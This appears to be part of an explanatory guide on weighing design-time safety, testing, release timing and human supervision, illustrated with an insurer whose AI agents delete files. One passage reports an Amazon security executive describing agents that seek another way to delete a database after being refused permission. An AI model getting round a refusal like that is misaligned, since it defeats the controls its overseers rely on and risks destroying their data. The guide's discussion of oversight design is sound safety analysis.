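Fast harm favours design-time assurance and automated monitors, because people can't react in time. Slow harm, such as the underpayment of claims, favours supervision.

Engineers can often make harm reversible, which also helps supervisors. If the insurer's database kept deleted files for 30 days, a mass deletion might cost $50,000 in staff time instead of $2 million, provided someone noticed it in time. That would save $975,000 a year, nearly as much as the automated check and weekly review, and would probably cost much less than $100,000.

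The more a system will be used, the stronger the case for safety work done before release. A specification review takes about the same effort whether the system runs a thousand times or a billion, while the effort of approving every action grows with the number of actions. Supervision can therefore be the sensible choice for a system that a company will use only a few dozen times.

Novelty makes both kinds of effort less effective, because reviewers don't know which cases to look for and supervisors don't yet know what correct behaviour looks like. A small release with a lot of supervision is usually best, because engineers can use the failures found there to decide what to test. The company can reduce the number of supervisors once surprises become rare.

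A fault found late in a system does less harm if the developer can update or recall it. A web company can replace its software in an hour, while the maker of an implanted device may need surgeons to reach it. But fast updates help only if somebody notices the fault, so a company that relies on them also needs to spend money on detection.

### Why safety standards put design first

Safety standards give a general order of preference for reducing risk. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, lists five options from most to least effective:

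1. Choose a design that eliminates the hazard.
2. Change the design to make the accident less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as an interlock that interrupts the sequence of events.
4. Add warning devices.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The insurer's first option would be an agent with no permission to delete files, followed by a 30-day holding area, a cap on the size of each run, an alarm to the database team, and finally a line in the staff manual.

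ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, has a similar three-step order. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* lists the steps as inherently safe design, protective measures, and information for users, which can include training. For example, designing a single-use device so that nobody can reuse it is better than printing a warning against reuse.

The options are in this order because a hazard removed by design stays removed when people are tired, badly trained or busy, while a warning depends on their response. The Department of Defense therefore doesn't let a programme rate a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings, however good they are. It also advises against relying on the fifth option alone where a failure could cause death or serious injury.

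The two standards rank alarms differently. BSI counts them among the protective measures, in the middle of the ISO order, while the Department of Defense ranks warning devices below engineered features. The lower rank seems more realistic for an alarm that depends on a person's response, because nurses respond slowly when most alarms are false.

The standards put design first when they rank ways of reducing a risk, but testing and red teaming are ways of discovering risks. The ranking therefore does not mean that testing should always get money before supervision. If a red team finds a fault, engineers may remove it, but the company could instead add a sentence to the manual, which is the weakest option in the ranking.

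The order does not replace the calculation either. The Department of Defense tells programmes to consider the cost, feasibility and effectiveness of each measure, and BSI says manufacturers must verify that a measure works and check that it creates no new risks. The order is a good starting assumption about which measures have high catch rates, but an organisation that has measured its own catch rates under realistic conditions should use those instead.

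The Department of Defense considers software failure probabilities too hard to estimate, so it sets the amount of checking by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. If an accident could kill someone and the software acts alone, developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. They must do the same if the software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in. They can skip the code analysis only if someone or something else has to complete the command and redundant, independent protections cover each hazardous condition. The possibility of intervention therefore reduces the required checking much less than in the aviation example, where counting on a pilot lowered the software from Level A to Level C.

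If a programme doesn't do the required work for the most dangerous software, it must record the risk as "high", and the manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. This practice is useful for any organisation because a named person must then accept the consequences of cutting the testing budget.

### When to stop testing and release

Researchers have also tried to calculate the best time to stop testing. Okumoto and Goel published a formula for this in 1980, which Nagaraju and Fiondella explain in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*. The formula assumes that a program starts with about *a* faults and that testing finds a fraction *b* of the remaining faults per day, so after *t* days engineers are finding *a* × *b* × e^(−*bt*) faults a day.

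Let *c*₁ be the cost of fixing a fault before release, *c*₂ the cost of one found after release, and *c*₃ the cost of a day's testing. Each fault found in testing saves *c*₂ − *c*₁, so testing is worth continuing until a day's savings fall to the cost of the day:

*a* × *b* × e^(−*bt*) × (*c*₂ − *c*₁) = *c*₃

Solving for *t* gives the best release time:

*t* = (1/*b*) × ln(*a* × *b* × (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / *c*₃)

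Deciding when to stop testing applies the allocation rule to one activity. Suppose a program has 100 faults, testing finds 1% of the remaining faults each day, a late fault costs $20,000 more than an early one, and testing costs $2,000 a day. The best release time is day 230, when about ten faults remain. Engineers are then finding about one fault every ten days, so the $20,000 saved by finding it before release equals the cost of the testing needed to find it. If a late fault cost $40,000 more than an early one, testing should continue until day 300, when about five faults would remain.

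Engineers don't know *a* or *b* and have to estimate them from the faults found so far. Nagaraju and Fiondella tried this on records of 397 faults, using invented prices and updating the estimates as the data came in. Following the formula's first recommendation to release would have cost $2.32 million, 21% more than the lowest possible cost. Waiting for many such recommendations in a row would have brought the cost within 0.3% of the minimum, but they could identify the ideal wait only because they had the complete data. They warn that most published release formulas are unused or untested.

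The formula is even less suitable for rare, serious failures. It gives every fault the same cost and the same chance of discovery, although the ten faults that remain on day 230 are probably harder to find than the other 90, and one of them could kill someone. It makes more sense to use the formula for ordinary bugs and handle catastrophic failures separately.

Software makers have a financial reason to release early. In the 2006 paper *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang model a company that can release a product with bugs and patch it afterwards. Developing a patch costs about the same however many customers receive it. A $1 million patching programme costs $100 per customer with 10,000 customers but only $1 with a million, so releasing early and fixing later becomes more attractive as the market grows. A maker of physical goods has to pay for each repair, so in the model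 the size of the market has no effect on quality.

Surprisingly, a software monopolist in their model releases the product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, so "ship now, patch later" isn't always a sign that a company is neglecting the public. But this reasoning suits bugs that mostly waste time. A patch for the Therac-25 could not have helped the patients it had already overdosed, and a company whose product can injure outsiders may not bear all the losses from releasing it too early.

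### Do late fixes cost more?

The release formula depends heavily on how much more a late fault costs than an early one. In the example with 100 faults, a difference of $20,000 justifies 230 days of testing, while a difference of $2,000 justifies none.

Many engineers believe that faults cost far more to fix late than early. A well-known chart in Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, based on large projects in the 1970s, shows late fixes costing up to about 100 times as much. The usual explanation is that one wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, along with the tests and manuals written for them.

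*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) looked for this effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and did not find it. Correcting a fault in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes during the requirements review and 24 minutes during system testing. The slowest tenth of fixes took at least 42 minutes during the review and at least 126 minutes during system testing. The later fixes therefore took about two to three times as long, but most of the differences in the study were too small to distinguish from chance.

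They also traced the evidence for the old rule. Nearly every citation they checked led back to Boehm's book or related work, and the original data were often no longer available. One later report listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples.

The new study also has important limits. All the teams used the same disciplined method, which includes a review after each stage, and the median project had six people and lasted 61 days. The data also end before the software reached customers. At a workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that faults in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, to fix after delivery as early on, though they didn't publish their data. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in complex systems and in software that needs high assurance.

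These results are good evidence against a universal hundredfold rule, but they don't show that late fixes are cheap for an aircraft or an insulin pump, because certifying and distributing a change to those products can take far longer than writing it.

For safety decisions, the engineer's repair time is often a small part of the cost. Correcting the insurer's seven-year rule to handle blank dates might take ten minutes either before or after release, but after release the company has already deleted 40,000 customers' files. An organisation should therefore estimate the harm, the recall and the repair separately, instead of multiplying the repair cost by 100.

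### How far to rely on people

Safety researchers also disagree about how much a design should depend on human judgement. Leveson's *Safety-III* ranks eliminating hazards first, reducing them second and limiting their effects last. Hospitals, for example, sometimes connect a patient's feeding tube to a line meant for medicine or oxygen. Connectors that don't fit each other cost more than universal ones, but they make this mistake impossible, while policies and careful checking only make it rarer.

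Resilience engineers, who study how people keep complex systems working, argue that no design can anticipate everything. As the blog post *safe by design* (2020) summarises the dispute, they see human adaptation as inevitable because operators have to fill the gaps that designers leave. These adaptations usually make the system safer, but investigators tend to notice only the ones that contribute to an accident. Leveson argues that if safety depends on such adaptations, the system's designers haven't done their job.

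The positions are closer than they sound here. Leveson wants designers to leave people room to handle unexpected events, and organisations to check that a design's assumptions still hold in use. In the tubing example, Leveson recommends both preventing the wrong connection and providing a way to reverse it before it does harm.

They differ more on what can be learned from success. Resilience engineers study normal work to learn how people prevent accidents. Leveson warns that a long run without losses mainly makes people overconfident, because it covers only the conditions they have already met. Both have a point. Pilots manage malfunctions on a fifth of normal flights, and accident records leave that work out. But the Therac-25's makers and users took years of treatments without a known overdose as evidence that the machine was safe.

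Leveson's argument is strongest for failures already on an organisation's list, because engineers can remove them or guard against them, and the resilience engineers' argument is strongest for those nobody has listed. Deep Space 1 survived the loss of its star tracker because people on the ground had the time, skill and authority to write new software. An organisation can roughly estimate how much it needs such people by counting the incidents that fit no class on its list. If three of last year's ten incidents did not fit, the list is far from complete, and the organisation should keep some expert time uncommitted.

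Neither position justifies assuming that a particular supervisor will catch a particular failure. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green concludes from research on human oversight that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. As a result, the policies make a faulty algorithm seem safe and shift the blame for its mistakes to front-line staff.

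Green proposes requiring an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm until it was approved. If the evidence is too weak, the agency shouldn't build the algorithm into its decisions, even with a person checking them.

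This is a sensible burden of proof for decisions about bail or child protection, where mistakes can ruin lives and the people affected didn't choose the system. But waiting for evidence can prolong worse decisions, since Green also cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately and consistently than officials. For lower stakes, an organisation could start with a small trial that measures oversight while the system is in use. Until it has results, it should give supervisors little or no credit in the calculation. Green criticises oversight by people who judge individual decisions as the algorithm makes them, so the criticism applies less directly to people who review months of records for patterns.

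Companies that use AI agents have begun to make similar criticisms. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said in 2026 that people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions do the job well at first but soon do it poorly (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). Amazon instead forbids certain destructive actions outright, caps each agent's permissions, and narrows them further for each task. Its logs record which agent acted and for whom, and the person who deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does.

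The argument about attention fits the experiments on approval, though Amazon has an interest in agents that need less human labour. Brandwine acknowledges that none of the controls Amazon proposes instead is foolproof, and describes agents that look for another way to delete a database after being refused permission. Making someone responsible may encourage them to deploy agents more carefully, but it doesn't stop a bad command once an agent has issued it.

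Amazon also still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes an incident in which an AI agent inferred advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that advice contributed to lost orders. Amazon responded by having senior engineers review more AI-assisted changes. This is consistent with Brandwine's criticism, because an expert examining a few important changes is doing a different job from someone clicking through hundreds of routine requests.

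### When to revise the split

Every number in the calculation applies to a particular version of a system in a particular use. The Department of Defense requires programmes to keep looking for hazards after a system enters service, and to watch for changes in its users, interfaces, hardware, software and missions. If a risk turns out to be higher than estimated, someone with the right authority has to accept it again. A company can similarly decide before release which events will require a new calculation and who will do it.

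An incident is the most obvious reason to revise the split. With the automated check in place, the insurer expects an irreversible command to get through about once in 18 years. If its estimates are right, the chance of one getting through in the first year is only about 5%. If that happens, the insurer may have been unlucky, but it should suspect the estimates, find out which layers checked the command and why they didn't block it, and check whether other failures could get through the same way.

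The company learns much less from a year without such an incident. If its estimates are right, the chance of such a year is 95%. If the true rate is five times as high, the chance is still 76%, so one good year is a poor reason to cut the budget. Near misses and the automated check's record of blocked commands will show a change sooner.

An update is another reason to revise the split, even if it changes only the agents' tools, their permissions or the monitor. The company should repeat the tests that the change could affect and increase supervision for a while. If staff normally review 1% of the agents' records, they might review 10% in the first month after a major update.

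Wider use changes the relative value of the options. Suppose the insurer doubles the agents' workload and the expected losses double too. With the automated check in place, review and red teaming would save $332,000 a year and still cost $100,000. Human approval would save about $84,000 but cost $200,000 because there would be twice as many requests. New kinds of user or customer also matter because they may bring failures that are not on the list.

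Falling scores on seeded faults can reveal that supervision has weakened before a real failure gets through, but small samples vary by chance. If supervisors caught 35 of 50 seeded faults last quarter and 30 this quarter, the company has little reason to react. A drop from 35 to 25 would happen by chance only about one time in 20, so the company should insert more faults to check. If the larger sample confirms the drop, the company should lower the catch rate in its calculation at once. Before paying for more supervisors, it should find out whether the current ones have stopped looking, stopped recognising the danger or stopped acting on it.
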